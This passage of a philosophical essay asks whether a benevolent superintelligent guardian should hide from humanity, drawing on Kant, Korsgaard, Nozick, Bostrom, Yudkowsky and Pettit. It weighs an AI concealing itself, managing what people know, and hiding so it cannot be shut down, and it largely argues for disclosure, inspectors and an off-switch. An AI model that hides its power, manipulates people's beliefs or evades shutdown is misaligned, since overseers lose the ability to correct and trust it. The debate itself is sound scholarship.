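The same point applies to drivers. According to a lecture abstract from UTRC, an American transport research centre, drivers with better brakes go faster or brake later, and so consume the extra safety "as a performance benefit". Getting home sooner is a real benefit. If a driver has judged the brakes correctly and endangers nobody else, it is hard to see what has gone wrong. This is also true of someone who stops testing a smoke alarm he no longer needs. He may lose something valuable, such as pride in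 looking after his family, but that is a separate worry about the meaning of effort.

Other people do misjudge their protection. The pedestrians on the painted crossings seem to have relied on drivers who were no more careful than before. If the supposed guardian in the example does nothing, the harm is still 6*x*. If the woman believes it is only 2*x*, she chooses 4, gains 24, suffers harm of 24 and ends up with nothing, instead of the 4 she would have netted without the false belief. Overconfidence matters much less when the guardian is real. If it cuts the harm to 2*x* and she believes there is no harm at all, she chooses 5 and nets 15. That is slightly less than the 16 she could have had, but more than the 12 she gets when the guardian hides. With these numbers, she loses more when the guardian hides to prevent overconfidence than she would from being overconfident.

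Harm to third parties is a better reason for hiding the policy. De la Garza and colleagues point out that drivers who go faster because their own cars protect them endanger pedestrians and cyclists. If the keeper of a flood wall becomes lazy, the whole town may flood. Students who decide not to become surgeons may be choosing sensibly for themselves, but if the guardian stops working in fifty years, other people will need operations. These harms to others correspond to *e* in the example, and they would have to be fairly large to outweigh what people gain by knowing the truth.

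Whether the passivity case justifies hiding depends on why people would end up worse off. If they knew exactly what the guardian can and cannot do, and each person suffered the consequences of his own neglect, they would have no reason to neglect the things it can't make up for. Towns would flood only if people misunderstood the guardian, cared too little about their own future, or left others to suffer the consequences. Misunderstanding might have a simpler remedy than hiding.

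### Announcing the limits

The guardian could reveal itself and tell people what it will not do for them. If it can't hold back every flood, it only has to say so. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* recommends something similar for search engines, which might be able to detect illness from what people type. If companies disclosed this, users might assume that the search engine would warn them of any disease, and so not see a doctor even when they felt they should. But only about 16% of users searched for relevant symptoms before their diagnosis, so the system would miss many cases. The article suggests that a screening service should tell people when it is unlikely to be able to screen them. It does not report evidence that users would skip appointments or that such warnings would prevent this.

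Announcing a limit is harder when the guardian could give more help but has decided not to. In the earlier example with *e* equal to 3, the total benefit is 6 if the guardian hides and 4 if it openly helps everyone. If it instead openly promises to protect only people whose risk is 2.5 or less, the woman chooses 2.5, because she would lose all her protection by taking more risk. She nets 13.75, others lose 7.5, and the total is 6.25, slightly better than with hiding. The guardian could also set the limit at 2 and get the same result as by hiding. So in this example, an open guardian that can see how much risk people take, and can keep its word, never does worse than a hidden one.

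The limit has to depend on what people do. If the guardian instead gives everyone weaker protection, reducing the harm only to 4*x*, the woman chooses 3 and nets 9. Others lose 9, so the total is zero, which is worse than either hiding or helping everyone openly.

The guardian will find it difficult to keep its word. Suppose someone ignores the limit, takes a risk of 4 and gets into trouble. Her expected harm is 24 if the guardian refuses to help and 8 if it relents, so a benevolent guardian will want to relent. If people expect it to, the limit won't deter them, and the Samaritan's dilemma returns.

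Sescon describes two common proposals for escaping the Samaritan's dilemma. The helper can publicly commit in advance to rules that make help conditional, or it can hand the decision to an agent instructed to follow such rules. Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, also mention Buchanan's proposal for institutions that keep personal involvement out of welfare programmes. A machine guardian might have an unusual advantage here, because it could build a simpler rescue system that follows the announced rules and that it cannot override.

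Some people would still test the limit, and some of them would die even though the guardian could have saved them. A hidden guardian also lets people die, to stay hidden or to keep others careful, though this may seem less bad. If people believe an announced limit, few will go past it, so the guardian will seldom have to refuse anyone, whereas a hidden guardian must keep letting disasters happen to stay hidden. The people who die under an announced limit will also have been warned, unlike those a hidden guardian lets die.

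Conditional help works badly when withholding it would hurt people who aren't at fault. If the keeper of the flood wall is lazy, the guardian can't reasonably let the town drown to teach him a lesson. It could inspect the wall and fine him, which is closer to Hedlund's condition about control. People might find this intrusive, although Tegmark's hidden guardian already watches everything they do. The problem is harder when no single person is to blame, as when each of a million people slightly neglects a skill that everyone may one day need. If a visible guardian can't find a rule or incentive that preserves the skill, it has a stronger reason to hide.

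An open guardian, unlike a hidden one, can also let people help set the limits. De la Garza and colleagues describe studies of pizza-delivery drivers whose stores wanted them to stop completely at intersections at least 80% of the time. Drivers at one store helped set this goal, while managers imposed it at another. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped set it also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more.

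## Loss of meaning

People who knew about a guardian might keep repairing their flood walls but feel that their efforts no longer mattered. Tegmark gives a similar reason for hiding the protector god. In 1788, seven years before he published his formula of publicity, Kant made the related argument that it is good for us that God does not show himself plainly.

### Kant's puppet show

The argument comes from Kant's *The Critique of Practical Reason*. Kant holds that reason cannot prove that God exists, and he admits that nature seems to have treated us like a stepmother by giving us minds too weak for the task. He then asks what would happen if our minds were strong enough. His answer has five steps:

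1. If we could prove that God exists, we would be as certain of it as we are of what we see. God and eternity would stand constantly before us.
2. We would then do what the moral law commands, because we would always have a powerful outside incentive to do it.
3. Most of us would obey from fear and a few from hope, but nobody from duty, since reason would no longer need to gather its own strength against temptation.
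4. Actions have moral worth only if people do them from duty.
5. So our actions would have no moral worth.

If we knew for certain that the "Governor of the world" existed, our conduct would become a puppet show, in which "everything would gesticulate well, but there would be no life in the figures". He lets us only guess at his existence, so we can still do right because it is right.

Kant, who proposed the publicity formula, thus praises a governor, God, for staying hidden because of how knowledge would affect the governed. Nobody in the passage objects to God. Knowledge would even improve people's outward behaviour, unlike in the passivity case. If people reacted to a guardian as Kant expects them to react to God, they would keep the flood walls in excellent repair, but their reasons for doing so would be the problem.

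Kant is writing here about God and the limits of human knowledge, though, not defending secret government, whereas his formula of publicity concerns people who have rights against one another. He is also tentative, saying only that the limits on our knowledge may be as well arranged for us as the rest of nature. His God hides much less than a guardian does, since everyone can know the moral law and Kant thinks we are entitled to believe in God without proof. Kant could even publish the reason God is hidden without spoiling its effect, because a reader who accepts the explanation still has no proof that God exists.

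The third step is open to doubt. *Kant on the Wise Adaptation of Our Cognitive Faculties* reports Eric Watkins's objection that knowing about divine rewards and punishments need not stop anyone from acting from duty. Kant seems to think that we can always act from duty, whatever our inclinations. A shopkeeper who knows that an inspector is watching can still give the correct change because it is the right thing to do.

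Tyler Paytas defends Kant in *God's Awful Majesty Before Our Eyes* (2017), arguing that people develop virtue by experiencing conflict between morality and self-interest, and that they would lose this experience if God revealed himself. The shopkeeper might then never find out that he can be honest at his own expense. But this argument gives a guardian little reason to hide if the guardian neither rewards nor punishes anyone. A woman who finds a wallet full of cash can still gain by keeping it, even if she knows that a guardian would save her from drowning.

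### The debate about a hidden God

John Hick, a later philosopher of religion, offered another reason why God might hide. He thought that people could freely come to know and love God only at an "epistemic distance", in a world that does not force God's existence on them. *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy*, a critical article on Hick, explains that people in such a world have to make an effort to accept that there is a God, and have to keep making it afterwards. This reason is of little use to a guardian unless it wants people to love it, and the guardian may be hiding partly to avoid such a relationship.

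Hick also thinks that people need real hardship to develop good characters. In *Philosophy of Religion* (1963), he imagines a paradise in which nobody can come to harm. A murderer's knife turns to paper, a robbed bank finds its money back in the safe, and a climber who falls floats to the ground. Hick thinks that courage and generosity would have no place there. In his paradise, everyone can see the protection working. If the money reappeared before anyone opened the safe, the robber would still believe that he had harmed somebody. It is less obvious what would be missing in that case.

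Richard Swinburne and Michael Murray are more concerned with moral freedom. Swinburne argues that a real choice between good and evil requires temptation. If God's presence were obvious, the wish for his approval and the fear of punishment would leave most people with little temptation to do wrong. Murray compares the threat of hell to a robber's threat, which leaves the victim very little freedom to refuse. According to Biblical eLearning's lecture on Murray, how compelling a threat is depends partly on how harmful the consequences seem and how imminent they are. Since the traditional threat of hell is so severe, Murray thinks God protects people's freedom by not making his existence too plain.

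*Hiddenness of God* (Dougherty and Parker, 2015) describes a milder worry, that people who are certain God is watching them may not act from the best motives. This one could apply to a guardian that watches everything, as Tegmark's does, because people may behave well for an audience even if it never punishes them. They would have much less reason to do so if the guardian watched only rivers and nuclear missiles.

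J. L. Schellenberg takes God's hiddenness as a reason to think there is no God. A perfectly loving God, he argues, would make sure that everyone open to a relationship with him could at least believe he exists. But some people are open to one and reasonably don't believe. This is one of several arguments from nonbelief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* distinguishes arguments that nonbelief is incompatible with God's existence from arguments that it is only evidence against God's existence.

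Schellenberg replies to defenders of hiddenness that people could be sure of God without feeling an irresistible threat, since they might still expect forgiveness or care more about tonight's pleasure than about a distant punishment. This seems right, since devout believers often give in to temptation. The reply also weakens any argument that draws conclusions about the guardian from the case of God. If even a God who punishes could be known without destroying moral freedom, knowledge of a guardian that only rescues people is less likely to destroy it.

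Many religious people are convinced that a powerful and loving being watches over them, and they don't usually conclude that their lives are pointless. In 2014 the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener reported that, in survey data from 132 countries, people in poorer countries were more likely than people in richer ones to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Greater religiousness seemed to explain part of the difference. This is a correlation, and most believers don't count on God to catch them when they fall off a ladder. A guardian that reliably did so might affect them differently.

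### Real and felt stakes

Tegmark's protector god hides so that people still feel in control, but this preserves meaning only if the feeling is enough. A surgeon may find her work meaningful because her patients live or die by what she does. If she is wrong about this, she will still feel that lives depend on her work, although they don't.

Suppose that meaning requires real stakes, and that a guardian would save any patient the surgeon couldn't. Her work then lacks some of the meaning she finds in it, whether or not she knows about the guardian. Keeping the guardian secret only stops her from noticing the loss. If she only needs to believe that the stakes are real, secrecy does preserve the meaning of her work, but it makes that meaning depend on a false belief.

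| What the guardian does | If meaning requires real stakes | If felt stakes are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Removes most stakes and hides | Meaning disappears, but nobody notices | Meaning survives |
| Removes most stakes openly | Meaning disappears | Meaning mostly disappears |
| Leaves most stakes in place and hides | Meaning survives | Meaning survives |
| Leaves most stakes in place openly | Meaning survives | Meaning survives if people understand what the guardian does |

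In the table, hiding the guardian makes a large difference only when the guardian removes most stakes and felt stakes are enough for meaning. Perhaps meaning requires stakes that are both real and felt. Hiding would then help only if the stakes were real and people who knew of the guardian would wrongly believe they weren't. In that case the guardian might do as well by explaining what it does and doesn't do.

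The surgeon may also need less than "real stakes." Having a second good surgeon on call does not make her operations worthless, because she still saves her patients even if they would have survived without her. Someone who cares about doing good, and not about being irreplaceable, could say that a guardian that stands by and never has to act does not make their work worthless either.

### The climber

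A climber uses no rope, and part of what she values about the climb is that her life depends on her grip. She doesn't know that a guardian would catch her if she fell. She reaches the top without slipping.

The climber was wrong about the danger, but she made every move herself, and the unseen guardian played no part in the climb. She resembles the man in an example Harry Frankfurt published in 1969, who decides to do something that a hidden controller would have made him do if he had decided otherwise. Frankfurt thought the man was responsible for what he did because the controller played no part in it.

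The climb also seems to count as an achievement. In her 2015 book *Achievement*, Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes some result. A process is difficult if it takes intense effort, even if it isn't dangerous. To cause the result competently, the climber must understand well enough how her actions bring it about. She does understand this, since her false belief is only about what would have happened if she had fallen.

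If the guardian had secretly steadied a loose rock under the climber's hand, she would have achieved less. The guardian would have caused part of her success, and she would be mistaken about how she succeeded. The inventors whose ideas came from Tegmark's protector god lose even more. They may have worked hard to develop those ideas, but they are proudest of having thought of them, and the god did that.

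A climb's meaning may depend less on mortal danger than people think. Most climbers knowingly use ropes and still find climbing worthwhile. A rope removes much of the risk of death but leaves the risk of not reaching the top, while a helicopter removes both. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2024) points out that people could already hire a helicopter to the summit of Everest, but everyone knows that this would be cheating. A known guardian that caught climbers but never lifted them up would be more like a rope than a helicopter. It would still spoil the climb for those who want the danger to be real, and hiding the guardian would only conceal from them that it isn't.

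### Help that takes away control

*Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009), an essay on how a far more intelligent agent might help people, identifies two ways such help can go wrong. The help may be so strong that what happens to people no longer depends on their choices. Or people may believe it is so reliable that they no longer feel pressure to use their own strength. Hiding the help or lying about it can prevent only the second problem.

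In an example from Yudkowsky, an AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 but wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. On one view, you made 99.975% of the money yourself. On another, you had no real control over the total, because if you were going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and given you the whole million.

Suppose instead that the AI gives you $1,000,000 no matter what you earn, and you earn the same amount as before. You now have $1,999,750, and every dollar you earned made you a dollar richer. This AI gave you 4,000 times as much as the first one did, but on the second view it interfered less with your life.

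If that view is right, counting a guardian's interventions doesn't tell us how much control it takes from people. We would need to know what it would have done if they had chosen differently. A guardian committed to bringing every life up to a fixed level of happiness might hardly ever act, because people mostly reached that level by themselves. Their efforts would still make little difference to whether they reached it, since the guardian would have made up any shortfall. They could never discover this from what happened to them, and if the guardian hid, they would go on believing that their happiness depended on them.

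Yudkowsky considers whether the AI could pretend that it won't help when things get bad. He remarks that this trick didn't work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, two heads of the American central bank, though a superintelligence might deceive people better. He rejects the idea because people can care about facts as well as feelings. Someone who wants to steer her own life doesn't get what she wants just by believing that she is steering it.

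### The experience machine

Robert Nozick argued for a similar conclusion in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, unaware that you were there, and seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that we would refuse to plug in, because we want to do certain things, be a certain kind of person and be in contact with reality.

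The ropeless climber is much better off than the person in the experience machine. She climbs a real mountain and is really brave, and her contact with reality is incomplete only in that she is wrong about the danger. So someone can consistently refuse the machine and accept a hidden guardian if he objects to doing nothing but doesn't mind being mistaken about the danger.

Nozick's less famous "result machine" is closer to a powerful guardian than his experience machine is. It produces whatever results you would have produced. The novel exists and the sick recover, so the results are real. Nozick suspected that we would still be dissatisfied, because we want to live our lives ourselves rather than have machines live them for us. This counts against a guardian that invents things on people's behalf, even if it stays out of sight, but hardly against one that waits under a cliff to catch people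 who fall.

People may reject the experience machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. For a 2010 paper, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay. They may have chosen this even though they valued reality, because they had a familiar life to lose and no idea what would replace it. But the result should make us less confident that everyone who learned about a guardian would wish the illusion had never existed.

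### Finding meaning under a known AI

A guardian would have less reason to hide if people could find meaning while knowing about it. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning in a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, cites examples from it, such as tiny robots that could exercise your body while you slept and an AI that could put new skills into your brain without any study. Bostrom's utopians know that their effort isn't needed, so any meaning they find must be compatible with knowing that.

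One of his suggestions is "artificial purpose", in which an AI designs challenges for people to take on. People can also create purposes for one another. Alexander describes an example in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber then has someone to help, and the person who pledged has helped him by giving him a purpose. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky. Both people know that the need exists only because they arranged it, though football also gives its players an aim that exists only because people invented it.

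Alexander prefers Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where the usual protection does not operate. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would really die. The zones would give people real stakes without deceiving anyone, but they would be hard to run, because a dying climber might change her mind and beg for help. If everyone had a safe word, the climber would have a rescuer after all. Alexander also wonders whether people who had learned too much could go somewhere to have the knowledge erased.

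Bostrom's more radical answer is that meaning may not require stakes at all. Hammerton contrasts this with Thaddeus Metz's view that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. If machines do everything better, people may have no value left to produce. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good would not be enough. If it is enough, people could find meaning under a guardian they knew about, however much it did for them. Hammerton finds Bostrom's view at least plausible, but notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against rival theories. Many people who want to be useful would probably not accept appreciating the good as a substitute.

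*Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is less hopeful about assigned purposes. It discusses the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels where superintelligent Minds look after contented humans. The humans want to feel useful, but Yudkowsky thinks that giving them small jobs that any Mind could do better and faster will not satisfy them. He has the same complaint about the Narnia stories, in which four children help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch, though Aslan could have done it without them.

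Yudkowsky would prefer to keep such powerful minds off people's playing field while people make a destiny for themselves. A hidden guardian may still be on the field without people knowing it. If Aslan had secretly defeated the Witch, and the children had gone home believing they had won the battle, they would have been prouder without doing any more.

### A guardian that prevents only extinction

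If a guardian acts only when humanity would otherwise die out, people still go bankrupt, lose wars and bury their children. Almost everything they do has the same consequences it would have had without the guardian, so the stakes in most lives are real.

Some stakes do disappear. An astronomer who watches for asteroids large enough to end humanity is no longer the last defence against them. But smaller asteroids could still destroy cities, and most people's work has nothing to do with extinction. People have also lost important stakes before without losing all purpose. An article in The Independent about Bostrom's book compares full refrigerators and meal-delivery apps to a medieval peasant's idea of utopia. People who no longer worry about famine generally find other concerns.

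Knowing about this guardian might even add meaning to people's lives. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we do matters to us partly because we assume other people will live on after us. If we knew everyone would die soon after our own deaths, we might see little point in starting long-term cancer research. A guarantee that humanity will survive would support such projects.

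A guardian with such a narrow task could also resemble the help that *Free to Optimize* recommends, which is a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to use. Yudkowsky observes that people don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know it doesn't adapt to individuals. They learn how it works and build accordingly. If everyone knew the guardian would prevent extinction and do nothing else, they could treat it the same way.

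This guardian therefore has little reason to hide for the sake of meaning. But its restraint means allowing every disaster that some people would survive, and a more generous guardian would prevent many of these. The more stakes a guardian removes, though, the more the case for hiding depends on the claim that lives can have meaning as long as people feel that something is at stake.

### Learning the truth late

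A woman might maintain a flood wall for forty years, proud that her town depends on her, and then learn that a guardian would have held back the water anyway. She wouldn't object to the guardian protecting the town, but it would seem to her that nothing had depended on her work.

If meaning requires real stakes, her work had lost its meaning before the disclosure made her aware of it. The guardian's protection caused the loss, and concealing that protection made the loss worse by keeping her from spending those years on something that did depend on her. The disclosure still hurts, and it may harm her further if she is too old to start again.

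If work is meaningful as long as the person doing it feels that something is at stake, her work was meaningful until somebody told her the truth, so the disclosure harmed her. But it could harm her only because the concealment had let her build her life on a false belief. If she had known about the guardian at twenty, she might have been disappointed for a while and then chosen other work, or chosen the same work for other reasons.

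We can't tell from her distress which account is correct. Thomas Nagel argued in his 1970 essay "Death" that betrayal is bad whether or not we discover it, and that this is why discovering it makes us unhappy. The woman may likewise be upset because she wanted the town to really depend on her. But she may also be grieving for a belief that had made her happy, and might have been content to keep it.

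A guardian deciding whether to reveal itself has to consider such distress on either view. The longer it hides, the more people arrange their lives around its absence, and the stronger this reason for staying hidden becomes. It was a much weaker reason to start hiding, since people who had always known about the guardian would have had no such belief to lose. People born after the disclosure would have none to lose either, so the guardian would have to weigh the woman's distress against the interests of people who could still choose their work knowing the truth.

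## Grounds for publicity that do not rest on resistance

Nobody in the passivity case resists the guardian, so Kant's argument from resistance does not show that the guardian's secrecy is wrong. But the guardian could still wrong people who would have welcomed it, either by keeping them ignorant or by holding so much power over them.

### Possible consent

Kant claims that the recipient of a false promise could not agree to it. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *The Right to Lie* (1986), takes this to mean that he cannot agree because he doesn't know what is going on, regardless of what he would have said if he had known. If you steal something that I was about to give you, I may not mind, but you still gave me no choice. If Kant were instead predicting that the recipient would refuse if he knew the truth, a guardian would have little to worry about in the passivity case, because people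 would gladly accept its help.

She also imagines a borrower whose false promise I see through. I want him to have the money, so I hand it over anyway. Even then I haven't accepted his promise. I have given him a present, or pretended to be fooled. Korsgaard concludes that people cannot agree to any action that depends for its nature and success on their ignorance or powerlessness. This gives us an argument against the guardian:

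1. It is wrong to treat people in a way that they have no chance to accept or refuse.
2. They have no such chance if the treatment works only because they don't know about it.
3. The guardian's policy works only because people don't know about it.
4. So the policy is wrong, even if everyone would have accepted it.

The premises don't depend on why people have to remain ignorant, so the argument applies to the passivity case as much as to the shutdown case. Korsgaard, in *What's Wrong With Lying?*, compares a lie to stealing a woman's voter registration card and voting in her place. The woman has a complaint even if the thief votes for the candidate she would have chosen.

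Most of Korsgaard's examples are lies, and her argument less clearly covers a guardian that only conceals itself. The guardian could catch a falling climber just as well if she knew the guardian was there, but her care depends on not knowing. She checks her rope because she thinks nobody will catch her, and in the passivity case the guardian wants her to go on checking. Korsgaard holds that everyone who contributes to an end must be in a position to choose whether to contribute. The keeper of a flood wall thinks he is protecting his town, but he is also serving the guardian's aim of keeping people self-reliant, and he never gets to decide whether to serve it.

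So the argument can cover concealment, but this version may cover too much. A baker's customers may be helping to pay for his divorce without knowing it, and he doesn't wrong them by keeping quiet. We need a reason to think that people are entitled to know about the guardian in particular. Wright (2019) suggests one in a dissertation arguing that consent, on Kant's standard, must be informed as well as uncoerced, and that people cannot be informed without access to certain kinds of expert knowledge. Wright is concerned with lies that undermine trust in experts, but a silent guardian can also make experts unreliable. If it has held back a river's worst floods for a century, an engineer's honest estimate of how dangerous the river is will be badly wrong.

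People may also be owed the truth because they ask for it. Korsgaard says that when someone requests the truth about his own life, others may withhold it only if they have evidence that he is mentally incompetent or irrational. It isn't enough that the truth will hurt, or that they dislike what he will do with it. She describes a physician who told a patient that he would probably die of his illness. The patient killed himself, and the physician resolved never to tell patients such things again. Korsgaard replies that the patient may have had good reasons, and that disagreeing with someone's decision is not evidence that he was incompetent. Her rule is stricter than the therapeutic exception in *Montgomery*, which lets a doctor withhold information to prevent serious harm to a patient's health.

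A guardian that doesn't answer when people ask whether it exists breaks this rule, since it stays silent because of what they would do if they knew. It can't justify its silence by calling them incompetent, because many of them would be sensible to relax if they knew. Looking after people's lives without asking them also gives the guardian a relationship with them, which weakens any claim that it owes them no answer because, unlike a doctor, it has no patients.

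A defender can reply that the test should not apply to every detail of an action. Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, explains that Onora O'Neill, who also interprets Kant in terms of possible consent, applies the test only to the fundamental maxim behind an action. A surprise party can therefore pass, because deceiving the guest is not part of its fundamental maxim. If the guardian's fundamental maxim is to avert grave harms, people could agree to that, and the guardian's secrecy might be a detail, like the secrecy of the party. But if the fundamental maxim is to keep people self-reliant by letting them think nobody will help, their ignorance is part of it. O'Neill adds that a kind of surprise that is fine between friends may be unacceptable paternalism when it serves a different maxim.

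Korsgaard allows another kind of exception. She treats possible consent as an ideal for ordinary life, but thinks we may depart from it when dealing with evil, for instance by lying to a murderer who hides his purpose while asking where his victim is. This could excuse a guardian for hiding from assassins, but could not easily excuse secrecy in the passivity case, where people neither deceive nor threaten anyone. Korsgaard also says the ideal can give implausible answers when nature is the obstacle, and a defender of secrecy might count people's tendency to relax as such an obstacle. But she criticizes even a philanthropist who looks for deserving people to give money to by pretending to conduct a survey. She calls his method underhanded, though she doesn't call him evil, and thinks the best response is to tell him that you know what he is up to.

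### Manipulation

Suppose a woman plans to leave her nephew a fortune but doesn't tell him, because she wants him to keep working. Few people would think she wrongs him. Now suppose she has died and the money is already his, but her executor doesn't tell him, for the same reason. The executor does wrong the nephew, even if the nephew is happier with a job than he would have been without one.

Both the aunt and the executor influence what the nephew does by controlling what he knows. Korsgaard describes a liar as operating another person's reason like a machine, choosing words that will produce the result he wants. She thinks people are tempted to do something similar without lying, such as by leaving a detail out of a story to ensure the reaction they want.

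The argument against the guardian is that it is wrong to get people to act as we want by managing the facts they reason from, and that the guardian does this in the passivity case. It could tell people about itself, explain why flood walls still matter, and let them decide. Instead it leaves them ignorant so that their own reasoning will lead them to mend the walls.

The reason for the secrecy matters here, because effect-dependent secrecy is more open to the charge of manipulation than secrecy from opponents, even though it sounds kinder. Police who conceal a raid don't want the gang to do anything for them, and a guardian that fears being shut down only needs people to leave it alone. In the passivity case, the guardian needs people to repair walls year after year because of a danger that is smaller than they think.

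Korsgaard takes from Kant the view that a person has the right to run her own life because it is hers, just as citizens have the right to vote whether or not they are good at choosing rulers. This right holds even if the guardian knows what is good for people. A consequentialist might instead object to benevolent lies on the ground that people are usually the best judges of their own good, but Korsgaard points out that this argument fails whenever somebody else is a better judge, and we have stipulated that the guardian predicts people's reactions correctly. Her view also counts against secrecy meant to protect people's sense of purpose, since she says it is not for you to decide for another person that "a deluded pleasure is better for her than an honest grief".

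A defender can say that the guardian leaves people reasoning exactly as they would if it didn't exist, since it adds no false premise and removes no true one they would otherwise have had. But the executor who keeps quiet about the nephew's inheritance could say the same, since he leaves the nephew as he would have been with a poor aunt. His silence is wrong because the money belongs to the nephew, whereas the aunt's plans were her own business. A guardian that only catches climbers is more like the aunt, because whom it means to help seems to be its own affair. If it watches everyone and decides which inventions they may have, it is more like the executor, because it controls things that already belong to the people it keeps ignorant. A guardian that lets ships sink to avoid suspicion is also doing more than withholding information.

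Another reply is that knowledge can sometimes interfere with people's reasoning. Darley and Latané thought that the students who failed to report the seizure were still torn over whether to help. If knowing about a guardian left people similarly torn beside a drowning child, hiding the guardian might protect their judgement. Korsgaard accepts paternalistic lies to severely incapacitated people and encouraging lies to children, who need confidence to become independent adults. So she might accept concealment from people whose judgement the knowledge would disable, but that would not justify concealment from people who would think the matter over and sensibly relax.

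### Accountability

Suppose the guardian adds something to a town's water that prevents strokes but makes all food taste of nothing. People complain to the farmers. A guardian that watches everything will probably hear the complaints and work out the cause, but it may still misjudge how much people mind losing the taste of food. They don't know there is anyone to tell, so they can't tell it that a few strokes would be better than a lifetime of tasteless food.

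The argument from accountability runs as follows:

1. Any agent can be mistaken about the effects of what it does, about what people want, or about its own motives.
2. Other people can catch such mistakes only if they know about the agent, and can get them corrected only if it has to respond.
3. Nobody should have great power over others without some way for mistakes to come to light and be put right.
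4. So nobody should have such power in secret.

This applies whatever the reason for the secrecy. It does conflict with our assumption that the guardian is benevolent and competent, but the people it protects have no assurance that it is.

People who find out that a powerful agent has been hiding should become more suspicious of it. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 out of every 100 agents with this much power are benevolent. A quarter of the benevolent ones hide, to keep people careful, and nine-tenths of the others hide, so that nobody will stop them. Then 20 benevolent agents and 18 others are hiding. Learning that an agent is hiding should therefore lower people's estimate of the chance that it is benevolent from 80% to about 53%. The drop would be smaller if many of the bad agents were too strong to need to hide.

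Suppose people discover the guardian by accident, and it explains that it hid only to keep them careful. They would find this very hard to check. Only the guardian could say whether it would have revealed itself to people who were going to stay careful anyway, and they doubt its word. If they now grow careless, that confirms the guardian's forecast but doesn't show that the forecast was its reason for hiding, since it may also have expected them to shut it down.

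The guardian might not know its own reason either. It forecasts that people would become careless if they knew about it, but while it hides, nobody can know about it and stay careful anyway, so it never sees the evidence that would most directly refute the forecast. An agent that enjoyed being in charge could go on believing the forecast for centuries.

Officials who keep secrets often assume that they know better than the public. David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that showing most people are ignorant isn't enough. We also need some reason to think that those in power are less ignorant, which means looking at how they came to power. With an AI, we would want to know who built it and what they built it to do, and nobody can investigate the origins of something they have never heard of.

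Accountability may also improve an agent's conduct before anyone has found a mistake. John Stuart Mill thought that people who have to explain themselves will avoid doing what they couldn't decently defend, even if their audience is not especially wise. But being watched also has drawbacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Madison believed that delegates to the American Constitutional Convention could change their minds because they met in secret, whereas they would have felt bound to positions they had taken in public. It also reports evidence from Ellen Meade and David Stasavage that publishing the minutes of central bank meetings makes expert advisers less likely to voice dissent. These are reasons to close a meeting, but not to hide the existence of the central bank.

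The guardian's best reply is that a few people could check it on everyone's behalf. Some parliaments let a small committee examine the work of the intelligence services on condition that its members keep what they learn secret. A guardian could reveal itself to a dozen inspectors, who could question it, report its mistakes and warn everyone if it turned out to be wicked. Everyone else would remain unaware of it and keep taking precautions such as testing their smoke alarms. If this works, accountability requires the guardian to reveal itself only to a few people.

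Allowing inspectors also gives the guardian a way to support its stated reason for secrecy, which is that people who knew about it would become careless. A dozen careless inspectors would not harm the world's flood defences, so a guardian worried only about carelessness has little reason to hide from them, except that they might talk. If it refuses even discreet inspectors, we should wonder what else it is worried about. But inspectors might be unable to judge a superintelligence that controls what they see, and the Government House objection would apply to them as a small elite deciding what everyone else may know.

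### Freedom as non-domination

A slave with a kind master may be able to do whatever he likes. His master never gives him orders and never punishes him. Philip Pettit, a political philosopher who set out his view in *Republicanism* (1997), thinks that this man is still unfree, because he does as he likes only while his master lets him. For Pettit, freedom is non-domination, which means that nobody has an unchecked power to interfere in your choices. His view supports a short argument:

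1. People are unfree if someone has an unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that power is never unkind or never in use.
2. The guardian has such a power over everyone.
3. So everyone under the guardian is unfree.

Pettit counts an act as interference only if it makes your choices worse, so catching a falling climber would not count. But a guardian that can cause a tyrant to have a stroke can do the same to anyone, and domination depends on what the guardian could do.

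The guardian's reason for hiding is irrelevant to this argument, and the hiding itself matters only indirectly. People would be just as unfree under a guardian that everyone knew about but nobody could restrain. But they can't set up checks on a guardian they don't know about, so openness is a step towards freedom.

Hiding the guardian might even spare people some of the usual humiliations of being dominated. Pettit thinks that free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and a slave, however kind his master, has reason to flatter him and watch his moods. People who don't know they have a master have no reason to behave like this, although on Pettit's definition the hidden guardian still dominates them.

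Critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that how free we are depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with us. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule his neighbours but hates the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. It seems odd to say that he makes his neighbours unfree. If that is right, a reliably kind guardian takes away little freedom just by being powerful. But unlike the giant, the guardian in Tegmark's story intervenes constantly, and it alone decides each time what counts as help.

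The guardian could also give up some of its power, for example by giving people a switch that turns it off. In the passivity case this would carry little risk, since nobody there wants to use the switch. But people can't use a switch they don't know about, so the guardian would have to reveal itself and accept the carelessness that followed. On Pettit's view freedom might be worth that carelessness, though people who care more about keeping houses dry than about non-domination may disagree.

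### Rawls's publicity condition

The political philosopher John Rawls held that citizens of a just society should be able to know the principles behind its basic institutions and the case for those principles. *Putting the Philosopher in the Model* (2021), a chapter in a book on secret government, describes the most demanding version of this condition, under which everyone in that society must have some kind of access to everything the philosopher says in working out what justice requires.

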